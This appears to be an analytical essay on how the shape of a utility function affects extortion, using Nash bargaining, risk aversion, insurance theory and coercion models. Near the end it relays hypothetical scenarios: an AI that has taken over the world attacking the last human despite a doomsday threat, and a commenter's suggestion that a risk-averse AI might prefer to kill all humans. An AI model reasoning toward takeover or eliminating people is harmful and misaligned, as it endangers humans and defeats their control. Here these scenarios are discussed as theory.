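# How the Shape of a Utility Function Affects What a Threatener Can Extract

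## Threats, concessions and the shape of a utility function

Extortion is a form of bargaining in which a threatener demands resources from a target and threatens harm if the target refuses. The concession is what the target gives up to avoid the harm. Its size depends on how bad the harm would be and whether the target believes the threatener would carry it out. It may also depend on how much each side values one more unit of resources when it already has many. Economists describe this with a utility function, a curve that assigns a value to every quantity of resources. Some agents value every unit equally, some value each unit a little less than the last, and some gain almost nothing from resources beyond a small amount.

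The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, treated nuclear deterrence, strikes and kidnappings as the same kind of bargaining problem, and much of the vocabulary for discussing threats comes from him. Later writers have extended this work to AI agents that negotiate for their owners, and to a far future in which groups with different moral views trade with one another. Forethought's essay on that future, *Convergence and Compromise*, warns that threats could cancel the gains from such trade.

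### How a threat differs from an offer

Threats and offers both take the form "if you do this, I will do that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion points out that a robber and a drug company could both propose "your money or your life". We can tell threats from offers by comparing what happens after a refusal with some baseline. People who keep their wallets normally walk home unharmed, so the robber's proposal makes refusal worse than normal and is a threat. A customer who refuses to pay a travel agent gets no holiday but is no worse off than before, so the agent's proposal is an offer.

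Choosing the baseline is harder than these cases suggest. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay set the terms of the philosophical debate, took it to be the normal or expected course of events, and then described a case in which "normal" can mean two things. A slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip one beating in return for a task. This is an offer if the baseline is what would predictably happen, but a threat if the baseline is what anyone may rightly expect from others. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout, sets out a different objection from Harry Frankfurt, who pointed out that a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than before but is only making a poorer offer.

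Writers on bargaining mostly base the baseline on the threatener's own motives. Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that the default is what an agent would have done if it were just maximizing its own utility. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a threat as announcing a harmful action that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in taking. In its example, Alice tells Bob to leave the local market or she will spend $100 on advertisements against his business. She gains nothing from the advertisements themselves. Schelling distinguished threats from warnings in the same way. A landowner who tells a trespasser he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway, but one who says he will shoot is making a threat.

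A threat is a conditional promise to make the target worse off than the default by doing something the threatener would rather not do. In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what each side gets without a deal. When one side makes a threat, the disagreement point is the outcome in which the threatener carries out the threat.

The default determines what a proposal is called, but it has little to do with how much the recipient will pay. A robber's victim and a drug company's customer both weigh losing the money against dying. Baumann therefore treats extortion and ordinary bargaining as having the same payoff structure and looks for differences elsewhere, such as the fact that paying an extortionist encourages more extortion while buying from a merchant encourages more trade.

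### Utility over resources

Few agents want resources for their own sake. In *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, mako yass defines the utility of a quantity of resources as the value of the best outcome the agent could reach with it. Under this definition, extra units often add less utility because an agent uses its first units on the best opportunities, and when those run out, it uses later units on worse ones.

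Suppose a target holds 100 units and has one of three utility functions of x, the number of units it holds. Linear utility is x/100, square-root utility is √x/10, and satiable utility is 1 − e^(−x/10), which rises steeply at first and then flattens out just below 1. All three are zero at zero units.

| Units held | Linear, x/100 | Square root, √x/10 | Satiable, 1 − e^(−x/10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
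| 50 | 0.500 | 0.707 | 0.993 |
| 20 | 0.200 | 0.447 | 0.865 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.316 | 0.632 |

If each target loses half its holdings, the linear target loses half its utility and the satiable target loses less than 1 percent. The satiable target gets about 86 percent of its maximum possible utility from its first 20 units, which are its core. The other 80 units are surplus.

Preferences over gambles determine the utilities between the endpoints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) attributes the standard construction to Ramsey and to von Neumann and Morgenstern. In it, an outcome has utility 0.5 if the agent is indifferent between having it for sure and an even chance of the best or the worst outcome. A coin toss between 100 units and nothing is worth as much as a certain 50 units to the linear target, 25 to the square-root target, and about 7 to the satiable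 target. A utility function is concave if each unit adds less utility than the last, and for gambles over resources, concavity is equivalent to risk aversion.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems towards utility of the same form as the satiable curve, 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth and α sets the degree of risk aversion. Its examples mostly use an α of 0.01 per dollar, while the satiable curve in the table above has an α of 0.1 per unit. Unusually, an agent with utility of this form keeps the same attitude to a given gamble as it gets richer.

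The zero point and unit size of each utility scale are conventions, so entries in the table can be compared within a column but not across columns. For example, the table does not show that the satiable target is happier than the linear one at 50 units.

### Concave, bounded above, bounded below

People often confuse three properties that a utility function can have separately. It is concave if each extra unit is worth less than the last, bounded above if there is a limit to how good an outcome can be for the agent, and bounded below if there is a limit to how bad one can be.

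A concave utility function need not have an upper bound. Logarithmic utility, for example, rises without limit as wealth grows, though each equal gain in utility takes more money than the last. Every doubling of wealth is worth the same to an agent with this utility function. In the example from *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on conflict and cooperation over resources, going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

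Daniel Bernoulli used diminishing marginal utility to explain why nobody would pay a fortune to play the St. Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. As the History of Economic Thought Website's *Bernoulli and the St. Petersburg Paradox* recounts, the mathematician Karl Menger observed in 1934 that expected utility is still infinite if the prizes grow fast enough, and that only a ceiling on utility prevents this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives an example with prizes of 10², 10⁴, 10⁸ dollars and so on. If utility is the logarithm of the prize, the utilities are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and their chances are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. Each possible round therefore adds one unit to the expected utility, making it infinite.

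The square root also has no ceiling. Like the linear function, it has a floor, but only because nobody can hold fewer than zero units. The logarithm has neither a ceiling nor a floor, and it falls without limit as holdings approach zero. If x can be negative, to represent debts or harms worse than destitution, the satiable curve also falls without limit but keeps its ceiling.

Some ethicists defend that lopsided shape. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill think a ceiling on the value of the future is at least worth considering, but that any meaningful floor is implausible. They argue that if there were a floor, it could be right to add an arbitrarily large amount of suffering to a world already full of it for the sake of a few good things.

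A ceiling is also not enough to make an agent satiable. Changing the 10 in the satiable formula to 10,000 leaves the ceiling at 1, but an agent with 100 units is then only one percent of the way to it. Over that range the curve is almost straight, so an agent that loses half its holdings loses almost exactly half its utility. Moorhouse and MacAskill make the same observation about moral views whose upper bound is extremely high. An agent has a core and a surplus only if it can nearly reach the ceiling with what it has or might plausibly get.

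### Why curvature drops out when the threat is certain

Suppose the target holds W units and the threatener can destroy L of them. The target is sure that refusal will bring the loss and equally sure that payment will prevent it. If it pays a concession of c units it ends with W − c. If it refuses it ends with W − L. Since it prefers more to less, its utility function u rises with every unit, and therefore

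u(W − c) > u(W − L) exactly when c < L.

The target does better by paying any sum under L and refusing any sum over it, so the most it will concede is L, where it is indifferent. This holds for any increasing u, whether or not u is concave or has a ceiling or floor.

Suppose L is 50 and the threatener demands 49 units. The linear target compares a utility of 0.51 if it concedes with 0.50 if it refuses, the square-root target compares 0.714 with 0.707, and the satiable target compares 0.9939 with 0.9933. The margins differ a great deal, but all three targets concede. Even the satiable target gives up 49 units to save one it barely values, because it would lose those 49 either way.

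A utility function that only ranks sure outcomes is ordinal, so any transformation that keeps the order represents the same preferences. The square-root and satiable curves are order-preserving transformations of the linear one. If there is no gamble and only resources are at stake, the three targets therefore have identical preferences and would respond to any demand in the same way.

Schelling relied on the same fact in a dispute with R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who had claimed that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the target more than the threatener. That test requires comparing one person's utility with another's. Schelling answered with a table of payoffs in which one player gives in to a threat they believe, and noted that any numbers ranked in the same order would give the same result.

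The result limits what the target will pay but does not predict the amount. In one of Baumann's examples, Alice and Bob each have $10,000, and Alice can press a button that would wipe out Bob's money but cost her $500. She demands $1,000. If Bob is certain that she will press the button if he refuses and will not if he pays, he would pay any amount below $10,000. The result does not explain why Alice should demand $1,000 rather than $9,000, and it does not account for future extortion. If paying would lead to further losses of a known size, Bob has to subtract them from the $10,000, which lowers the most he will pay by the same amount for every curve.

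### Where curvature matters

Real threats are rarely certain. Let p be the chance that the threatener carries out the threat after a refusal. The most the target will pay is now the c that solves

u(W − c) = p·u(W − L) + (1 − p)·u(W).

A target with linear utility will pay up to the expected loss, pL. A target with concave utility will pay at least that much, because refusing is a gamble and it will give something up to avoid one. With an even chance of losing 50 of 100 units, the linear target will pay up to 25, the square-root target about 27 and the satiable target about 43. The satiable target pays the most even though the threat endangers less than one percent of its utility. A target with logarithmic utility would pay almost everything it owned to avoid any chance, however small, of losing it all, because its utility has no lower bound.

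The differences nearly vanish for small stakes, because any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a short stretch. When facing an even chance of losing one unit, all three targets concede between 0.50 and 0.52 units.

Curvature also matters when the threatened harm is something other than lost resources. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Alice extorts Bob by threatening to mistreat animals, which he cares about and she does not. Bob must weigh that harm against a payment in resources, so how much he will pay depends on how much he values the units he would give up. Suppose the target considers the harm as bad as a one-in-ten chance of losing all its resources. To prevent the harm for certain, the linear target would pay up to 10 units, the square-root target 19 and the satiable target about 77, because the satiable target can give up most of its surplus with little loss of utility.

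If a threat to destroy L units is certain to be carried out when the target refuses, the target will accept any payment between nothing and L, so a further theory is needed to determine the payment. The best known is the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' utility gains over the disagreement point. Those gains depend on the shape of both sides' utility functions, even when the target's limit does not.

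The threatener's utility function matters too, because making a threat is a gamble. If Alice has bound herself to press the button when Bob refuses, she ends with $11,000 if he pays and $9,500 if he does not, against $10,000 if she leaves him alone. With linear utility, she gains on average if Bob's chance of paying is above one in three. The threshold is almost the same on the square-root curve, at about 34 percent, but rises to about 51 percent on the satiable curve, since another $1,000 means little to someone who already has enough. A satiable threatener therefore needs a higher chance of payment before the same demand is worth making, and would not make some threats that a linear threatener would.

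There are three main views about how the shape of a utility function affects threats. The first is that linear agents press for larger concessions and win them, because they never stop wanting more. The second is that targets with bounded values are the easiest to coerce, because a threat to their small core endangers almost everything they care about. The third is that targets with unbounded values have the most to fear, because there is no limit to the harm a threatener can promise them. Defenders of these views are often talking about different parties or measuring different things. The claim about linear agents is largely about how hard threateners push. The claim about bounded targets is about the resources they would hand over, or what it takes to make them do so, while the claim about unbounded targets is about how much value a threat can put at risk.

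## The case that linear threateners win the largest concessions

Suppose a threatener can destroy all 100 of a target's units by using up 5 of its own, and both sides are certain that it will do so if the target refuses to pay. The target will then pay any sum below 100, whatever the shape of its utility function, and the threatener prefers any payment to losing 5 units on a punishment that brings it nothing. They have to bargain over where between 0 and 100 to settle.

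People who expect linear threateners to do best argue that the size of the concession depends on how much risk of a breakdown each side will accept for a slightly better deal. A threatener with concave utility gets most of what it wants from a moderate payment, so it has little reason to endanger that payment by holding out. A linear threatener values the last unit as much as the first, so it keeps pushing for more. Economists have made this argument precise, starting from the work of the mathematician John Nash.

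### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people should each expect to gain when they can cooperate in many ways. He assumed that they bargain equally well and know each other's preferences. He listed conditions that any sensible prediction should meet and proved that only one prediction meets them all, without modeling the people's offers and counteroffers.

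One condition is that the parties never settle on an agreement when another would be better for both. Another is that they gain equally if the situation looks the same from both sides. A third is that removing agreements they would not have chosen does not change their choice. The last is that the prediction does not depend on the zero point or unit of either utility scale.

The agreement that meets these conditions maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. To prove this, Nash took the agreement with the largest product and rescaled both utilities so that each side gains 1 from it. No other agreement can then offer gains that add up to more than 2, because if one did, some weighted coin toss between it and the first agreement would give a product above 1. All possible agreements therefore fit inside a symmetrical region whose upper edge is the line where the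 gains add up to 2. If everything in that region were available, the parties would have to choose the point where each gains 1, because it is the only point that is both efficient and equal. Removing the unavailable agreements does not change the choice.

For a threat, let v be the threatener's utility function, H its holdings and k the cost of carrying out the threat. As before, u is the target's utility function, W its holdings and L the loss it faces. The predicted concession is the c that maximizes

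[v(H + c) − v(H − k)] × [u(W − c) − u(W − L)].

Suppose the threatener starts with 5 units, and carrying out the threat would leave both sides with nothing. If both have linear utility, the product of their utility gains is proportional to (5 + c)(100 − c), which is largest when the concession c is 47.5. Each side then ends with 52.5 units. This agrees with Nash's result that two people whose utility is linear in money profit equally from a deal. In extortion, however, the target's "profit" consists of units it already owned. The split is equal because both sides' gains are measured from the point where the threatener has carried out the threat.

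### Choosing the threat

Nash's first paper excluded threats, because he assumed that neither person could affect the other without consent. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations where they can. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe the extended version as a two-stage game. First, each side independently chooses what it will do if they fail to agree. Those choices set the disagreement point, and the two sides then settle according to Nash's solution. Each side picks its threat for its effect on the settlement, and a threat that improves the settlement for one side worsens it for the other.

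When both sides have linear utility and can pay each other, a simple formula gives what each receives. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) credits it to Lloyd Shapley. Let s be the largest total the two sides could have between them. Let d be how far one side ends up ahead of the other if they do not agree, when each has chosen its threat to push this difference in its own favor. That side receives (s + d)/2 and the other receives (s − d)/2.

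In the example, s is 100 if we count only changes to the threatener's original holdings. If the threatener does nothing after a refusal, it finishes 100 units behind the target. If it carries out the threat, it loses 5 and the target has nothing, so it finishes only 5 behind. It therefore chooses the threat, which makes d equal to −5 and gives it 47.5. A threat that destroys L units at a cost of k is worth (L − k)/2 to a linear threatener facing a linear target. A threat to destroy 50 units at a cost of 1 would bring in only 24.5, so the threatener prefers the larger threat even though it costs more.

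The formula also explains why two sides that look evenly matched may not be. In one of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, two players can share at most 3 units, and neither can guarantee itself more than zero. But one of them has an action that leaves it exactly one unit ahead whatever the other does. Nash's solution gives that player 2 of the 3 units.

A threatener is in a weaker position if carrying out the threat would also hurt it. Kohlberg and Neyman extend the theory to many players and consider an official whose approval many people need. The official's power to block everyone is worth about a quarter of everything they produce. If blocking them without good reason would bring an expected punishment equal to half the lost output, that power is worth only about 6 percent of what they produce.

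Nash's two-stage game requires each side to carry out its threat if they fail to agree, even though it would then prefer not to. Abreu and Pearce reach the same payoffs in a setting where the players bargain repeatedly and each has a small chance of being a stubborn type that follows a fixed strategy. As that chance shrinks towards zero, a player can secure almost its full payoff from Nash's game by demanding that payoff in every period and carrying out the threat Nash's theory recommends while it waits for the other to give in. In a later paper, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (2015), they argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in long-running games like these.

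### Why the more risk-averse side gets less

The case for linear threateners rests mainly on a theorem that Alvin Roth proved in 1979, and Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler in 1981. As Rausser and Simon (2016) restate it in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, a bargainer gets more under Nash's solution when the opponent is more risk-averse but otherwise in the same position. One opponent is more risk-averse than another if its utility function is an increasing, concave transformation of the other's. The theorem applies when the outcomes are riskless, such as a definite division of a sum of money. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, call it one of the most frequently quoted results in the bargaining literature.

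Suppose a bargainer could settle now for a gain of g in utility over the disagreement point, or hold out for one more unit of resources, which would add g′ to its utility. If talks break down it loses g, so holding out is worthwhile only if the added risk of a breakdown is below about g′/g. At Nash's solution this ratio is the same for both sides. A threatener with a higher ratio than the target would run a greater risk to gain another unit than the target would run to keep it, so the concession would grow.

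When two linear parties settle at 47.5, each has 52.5 units to lose, so each would accept a risk of about 1/52.5, or 1.9 percent, for one more unit. If the threatener instead has square-root utility, it would accept a risk of only about 1/(2 × 52.5), half as much, while the target's position is unchanged. The concession therefore falls until both parties would accept the same risk, which happens at 30 units. The threatener then has 35 units to lose and the target has 70, and each would accept a risk of 1 in 70 for one more.

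The general proof follows the same steps. Making a bargainer more risk-averse replaces its gain g with φ(g), where φ is an increasing, concave function that is zero at zero. Its ratio becomes φ′(g)g′/φ(g). A concave curve that starts at the origin is less steep at any point than the line from the origin to that point, so φ′(g) is less than φ(g)/g. The new ratio is therefore smaller than g′/g. The bargainer is now less willing to hold out at the old settlement, so it gets a worse settlement against any opponent.

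The table gives the concession that Nash's solution predicts for several pairs, when the threatener starts with 5 units and the threat would leave both sides with nothing.

| Threatener's utility | Linear target pays | Square-root target pays |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 47.5 | 65 |
| Square root | 30 | 47.5 |
| Satiable | about 17 | about 23 |

The linear threatener wins the most against either target. The satiable threatener settles for about 17 units from a linear target because that brings its total to about 22, which gives it 89 percent of its maximum utility. The target's utility function matters just as much as the threatener's. A linear threatener gets 65 units from a square-root target, but a square-root threatener gets only 47.5 from the same target. This is exactly what two linear parties would agree on, because the curvature cancels out when both sides have the same curve and the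 same amount to lose.

How much a threatener can extract also depends on its wealth. A square-root threatener does badly in the table partly because it starts with only 5 units and a breakdown would ruin it. If it started with 500 units and the threat still cost 5, it would get about 46.9 units from a linear target, almost as much as a linear threatener would, because curvature matters little when the stakes are small relative to its wealth. For the same reason, curvature matters less when a negotiation is split into many small parts, and *Divide the Dollar and Conquer More* finds that with enough rounds both sides' attitudes to risk hardly matter. The theorem therefore gives linear threateners a large advantage only over rivals for whom the stakes are large.

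It is also unclear why attitudes to gambles should matter in the example, since both sides know exactly what will happen if they agree and if they do not. Roth's answer is that each bargainer faces "strategic risk" because it does not know what the other will do, so talks might fail. Volij and Winter object that this risk is outside Nash's model, which makes its influence on the outcome doubtful.

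Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, answers this objection with a model in which talks can fail. Two players each choose how tough to be. A tougher player gets a larger share if they agree, but toughness makes agreement less likely. In his simplest example, each player's share is its toughness divided by the sum of both, and the chance of a breakdown is that sum divided by 12. Two risk-neutral players each choose a toughness of 3, split equally when they agree, and fail to agree half the time. In other versions of the model, breakdowns are very rare and the split is still equal.

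Rasmusen shows that a more risk-averse player gets a smaller share. If we give one player in his simplest example square-root utility, that player's share falls from 50 to about 41 percent, while Nash's solution gives the player 33 percent of the same total. Talks also fail less often, about 41 percent of the time. Risk aversion still reduces a bargainer's share when the risk is explicit, but by less than in Nash's model.

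These results apply to bargaining over sure outcomes, so they do not show that linear agents always win. In *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, Roth and Rothblum (1982) found that risk aversion can help a bargainer when an agreement might leave it worse off than no deal.

### One final demand

Many threateners do not negotiate. A kidnapper may name a ransom and refuse to discuss it, without knowing how much the family can or will pay. Such a threatener must choose a single demand, and a higher one brings in more if the target pays but makes payment less likely.

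Suppose the target accepts a demand of c units with probability 1 − c/100. A threatener should expect this if it thinks the target's largest acceptable concession is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Suppose also that the threatener starts with nothing and loses nothing if the target refuses. It chooses c to maximize v(c)(1 − c/100), where v is its utility function.

| Threatener's utility | Demand | Chance that the target pays | Average payment |
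|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| Square root | 33 | 67% | 22 |
| Satiable | about 22 | 78% | 17 |

The linear threatener demands the most, and no threatener with a different utility function could collect more on average, because a linear threatener maximizes the average payment. But its targets refuse more often. If threateners always carry out their threats after a refusal, a linear threatener harms half of its targets, while a satiable one harms 22 percent.

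If the threatener starts with 5 units and would lose them by carrying out the threat, its best demands are 47.5, 30 and about 17, the same as the concessions Nash's solution gives for a linear target in the earlier table. The results match because both calculations maximize the product of the threatener's utility and 100 − c. In Nash's solution, 100 − c is the target's gain from a settlement, and here it is proportional to the chance that the target pays. Whether the threatener bargains or makes a single demand, concave utility leads it to settle for less because it has more to lose from failing to reach a deal than to gain from a slightly larger payment.

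Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, uses a similar model to study how much states demand from one another. A coercer demands part of something the target owns. If the target refuses, they fight a war in which the winner takes everything and the fighting harms both sides. If the coercer knows exactly how much the fighting would harm the target, it demands the most the target would give up to avoid the war, and the target always agrees. Greater military power then increases the demand but doesn't affect its chance of success.

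Threats can fail when the coercer does not know how willing the target is to fight. Suppose they dispute 100 units, each side would win a war half the time, and fighting would cost the coercer 10 units. It would also cost a tough target 10 units but a weak one 30. A tough target expects to keep 40 units if it fights, so it will give up at most 60, and a weak target expects to keep 20, so it will give up as much as 80. Only demands of 60 and 80 make sense, because the coercer could raise any smaller demand to one of these without making refusal more likely, and a demand above 80 would certainly cause a war. A demand of 60 always succeeds, while a demand of 80 succeeds only against a weak target and otherwise leads to a war worth 40 units to the coercer on average.

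Sechser's coercer has essentially linear utility, and in this example it demands 80 whenever it thinks the chance of facing a tough target is below 50 percent. A coercer with square-root utility and 10 units of its own would demand 80 only if it thought that chance was below about 25 percent. When the chance is between 25 and 50 percent, the linear coercer demands 80 and risks war, while the square-root coercer asks for 60 and gets it.

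Sechser varies the coercer's power, which has an effect similar to making its utility less concave. A more powerful coercer can do more damage to its target and suffers less in a war, so it is more willing to gamble on the higher demand. Sechser concludes that powerful coercers may be less likely to succeed without fighting, and that threats should succeed more often against targets with a reputation for toughness because coercers demand less of them.

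In his historical example, the Soviet Union demanded territory and a naval base from Finland in 1939 to help defend Leningrad. Stalin was confident that the Finns would not resist and hardly reduced his demands. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. Finland eventually gave up more territory than Stalin had first demanded, but perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died. A threatener that makes large demands may still get the resources after a refusal, but with much greater losses.

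Sechser also considers a coercer that might return with a second demand. A weak target then has a reason to refuse the first, since fighting makes it look tough and leads the coercer to ask for less next time. In the example, if the second dispute is worth half as much as the first, a weak target will give up only 70 units in the first round instead of 80. The coercer can still gamble on finding a weak target, but it has less to gain.

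### Agents that share and agents that gamble

*All About Concave and Convex Agents* extends the argument beyond bargaining models. Yass expects shared plans to be easier to make with concave agents, because they prefer stable conditions and mind sharing less. Convex agents, which value each extra unit more than the last, prefer to gamble for everything.

In one of Yass's stories, an agent whose utility doubles with every extra unit has taken over the world except for one townhouse. The last human lives there and threatens that, if the agent attacks, he will set off a bomb that would destroy the accessible universe. The agent calculates that an attack has one chance in 80 billion of succeeding, and it attacks anyway. No threat against its holdings could have deterred it, because the townhouse would add so much utility that even this small chance of getting it outweighs the near certainty of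 losing everything.

Convex threateners make larger demands than linear ones but win less on average, even when the convexity is milder. In the single-demand model, a threatener whose utility is the square of its payment asks for about 67 units, and the target refuses two times out of three. The threatener collects about 22 units on average, the same as one with square-root utility.

Two convex agents might agree to a lottery instead of fighting. Volij and Winter point out that when two risk-loving people bargain over a dollar, Nash's solution has them toss a coin for all of it. Making either of them more risk-loving does not change the odds, so it gives that person no advantage. One commenter on Yass's essay proposes a similar deal for the townhouse. The human could offer the agent a lottery with a slightly better chance of winning the house than an attack would give it, on condition that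 it hands back the world and shuts down if it loses. The agent would prefer this lottery to attacking. But as another commenter replies, the loser would have little reason to keep its promise once the result was known.

Concave agents are not always safer to deal with. A commenter suggests that an AI that dislikes risk might prefer killing all humans to living alongside them, since the survivors could one day build a weapon such as the bomb in the story. A cautious threatener makes small demands when refusal is the main danger, but if the target itself is a danger, it may prefer to eliminate the target rather than bargain.

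Yass does not know whether advanced AI systems would be concave or convex. Diminishing returns push most agents towards concavity, but designers might reward a learning system more steeply for later improvements because those are harder to find. Commenters reply that a convex agent would keep staking everything on long shots and would almost certainly lose it all before becoming powerful. Linear agents have a weaker form of this problem, since they will also stake everything on a single bet if the odds are even slightly in their favor.

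## The case that targets with bounded values are the cheapest to coerce

Under Nash's solution, a threatener with linear utility gets 47.5 units from a target with linear utility but 65 from one with square-root utility. People who hold the second view think this gap becomes extreme when the target's values have an upper bound that it has almost reached. Such a target would hardly miss most of what it owns but cannot do without a small part of it, so a threatener who endangers that part can collect most of the rest.

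Suppose a threatener that can destroy all 100 of the satiable target's units demands 50 of them. The target would lose less than 1 percent of its utility by complying and might lose all of it by refusing, so it should comply even if it thinks the threatener is probably bluffing. The linear target would lose half its utility by complying, so it should refuse unless it thinks the threatener is more likely than not to follow through. The argument does not apply to targets that are still far below their maximum utility.

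Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* supports two parts of this argument. It suggests that some easily satisfied moral views could get a near-best future, by their own standards, from a small fraction of all resources. It also warns that a group could lose most of its resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. That warning is about people who are unwilling to make threats themselves, whether or not they are easily satisfied. The whole argument has come up in online discussion of Forethought's proposal to train risk-averse AI systems, where critics worry that an adversary could control such a system by threatening to leave it with nothing.

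### The largest acceptable concession

The formula for an uncertain threat becomes simpler when the target could lose everything. If q is the chance that refusal leads to total loss, the most the target will pay is the c that solves

u(100 − c) = (1 − q)u(100) + q·u(0).

The last term is zero for all three targets. When q is 10 percent, each target will therefore pay until its utility has fallen to 90 percent of its original level. The linear target reaches that point with 90 units left, the square-root target with 81 and the satiable target with 23. The table gives the resulting limits for several values of q.

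| Chance that refusal leads to total loss | Linear target pays up to | Square-root target pays up to | Satiable target pays up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 31 |
| 1% | 1 | 2 | 54 |
| 10% | 10 | 19 | 77 |
| 50% | 50 | 75 | 93 |

The gap is widest for unlikely threats and disappears as q approaches 100 percent.

Economists know this equation from insurance theory. *Fear of Ruin* (Foncel and Treich, 2005) uses it to calculate how much people would pay to insure themselves fully against a chance of losing their entire wealth. The paper does not apply it to extortion, but the calculation is the same for a target whose payment removes the danger, even though the threatener both creates the risk and collects the payment.

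Foncel and Treich show that the premium for a very small risk is roughly the chance of ruin multiplied by u(W)/u′(W), where W is the person's wealth and u′(W) is the value of one more unit. This ratio, which economists call the "fear of ruin" coefficient, expresses the informal argument about core and surplus as a single number, because it divides the value of everything the target could lose by the value of the units it would pay with. At 100 units, the coefficient is 100 for the linear target, 200 for the square-root target and about 220,000 for the satiable one. To avoid a one-in-a-million chance of ruin, the satiable target would pay about 0.22 units and the linear target 0.0001. For the satiable target, the approximation quickly becomes inaccurate as the risk grows. At a chance of one in a thousand, it gives 220 units, more than twice what the target owns, while the exact answer is 31.

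Foncel and Treich also find that a risk-averse person's fear of ruin grows with wealth, because a richer person has more to lose and values each unit of the premium less. This effect is very strong for the satiable target. Facing a one-in-ten threat, it will pay up to all but about 23 of its units, however many it started with. If it owned 1,000 units, it would pay up to 977, while the square-root target would pay up to 190 and the linear target up to 100.

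The formula assumes that payment buys complete safety. If payment only cut the chance of ruin from 10 percent to 5, the satiable target would still pay up to 71 units, and the linear target about 5. A target would also pay less if it were uncertain how much it would have left. Foncel and Treich prove this for risk-averse people whose marginal utility falls more and more slowly, as it does on the satiable curve. If the satiable target faced a coin toss to win or lose 10 units whenever it escaped ruin, the most it would pay for complete safety would fall from 77 units to about 73.

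### Why a concave target never pays less than a linear one

The linear target's limit is a minimum for every concave target facing the same threat. To prove this, suppose the target owns W units. Refusal is a gamble that leaves it with W units or with nothing, and on average it keeps W − qW. Jensen's inequality states that the average utility of a gamble, for a concave utility function, is never more than the utility of the average outcome:

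(1 − q)u(W) + q·u(0) ≤ u(W − qW).

On a graph, the straight line joining two points of a concave curve never rises above the curve. The left side of the inequality is the utility of refusing, which equals u(W − c) when c is the largest acceptable concession. So u(W − c) is at most u(W − qW). Since more units always mean more utility, W − c is at most W − qW, and c is at least qW. The linear target concedes exactly qW.

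The proof does not require a ceiling, and it does not show how much more than qW a concave target will pay. Foncel and Treich rank concave agents by how much they will pay. Suppose one agent has utility function u and a more risk-averse agent has utility function T(u), where T is increasing and concave and T(0) = 0. At the highest price the first agent will pay for insurance, its utility is (1 − q)u(W). The more risk-averse agent's utility at that price is T((1 − q)u(W)). Because T is concave, this is at least (1 − q)T(u(W)), that agent's expected utility without insurance, so the more risk-averse agent will also pay that price and may pay more.

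This theorem does not rank the satiable target above the square-root one, because neither curve is a concave transformation of the other. Which target would pay more depends on how much they own. If each held only 10 units and faced a threat with a one-in-ten chance of taking them all, the square-root target would pay up to 1.9 units and the satiable target only 1.6. A satiable target that has little more than its core is not especially cheap to coerce, since it has to pay with units it needs.

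### How credible the threat has to be

A threatener may want to know how likely the target must think the punishment is before it will hand over a given sum. Rearranging the formula gives

q = [u(W) − u(W − c)] / [u(W) − u(0)].

The credibility a threatener needs is the share of the target's utility that the payment would cost.

| Concession demanded | Linear target | Square-root target | Satiable target |
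|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5.1% | 0.008% |
| 50 | 50% | 29% | 0.7% |
| 80 | 80% | 55% | 14% |
| 90 | 90% | 68% | 37% |

To get 10 units from the satiable target, the threatener only has to convince it that it has about a one in 13,000 chance of losing everything, compared with one in ten for the linear target. The satiable target gives up its last units much less easily. Raising the demand from 50 units to 90 multiplies the credibility needed by more than 50, because the additional units come increasingly from the core.

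The hard part of making a threat is usually making it credible. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, first given as a lecture in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) points out that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out harms the threatener. He lists four remedies: threateners can bind themselves irrevocably, put up a forfeit that they lose if they back down, leave the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do, or appear irrational. All four are hard to do convincingly, but a threatener does not need to be convincing against a satiable target, because a faint suspicion that the threatener is mad or bound to act could be enough to collect 50 units.

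### Threatening a risk instead of a certainty

A threatener could also create a real but limited risk of destruction instead of promising certain destruction. Schelling called this brinkmanship. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) explains how it can work even when the threatener cannot commit to anything.

In this model, a potential aggressor can start a war at any time, and a weaker party can pay it a continuous stream of tribute. If war would hurt the aggressor too, and its only choices are peace and all-out war, the aggressor gets no tribute, because the weaker party knows that the aggressor would not start a war that leaves it worse off.

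Schwarz and Sonin then let the aggressor take a visible action that starts a war only with some probability, such as firing a shot over the victim's head. The victim pays at an agreed rate, and whenever it underpays, the aggressor repeats the risky action until full payment resumes. If the aggressor ever lets an underpayment pass, the victim concludes that the aggressor will not act in future and stops paying for good. Carrying out the threat therefore preserves the aggressor's income, and it will take the risk as long as its expected loss from war is no greater than the expected value of the payments it saves. For example, suppose the aggressor would lose 5 units in a war and the action has a one-in-ten chance of starting one. Its expected loss is half a unit, and it has a nine-in-ten chance of collecting the future payments, so it is willing to act if they are worth at least 0.56 units.

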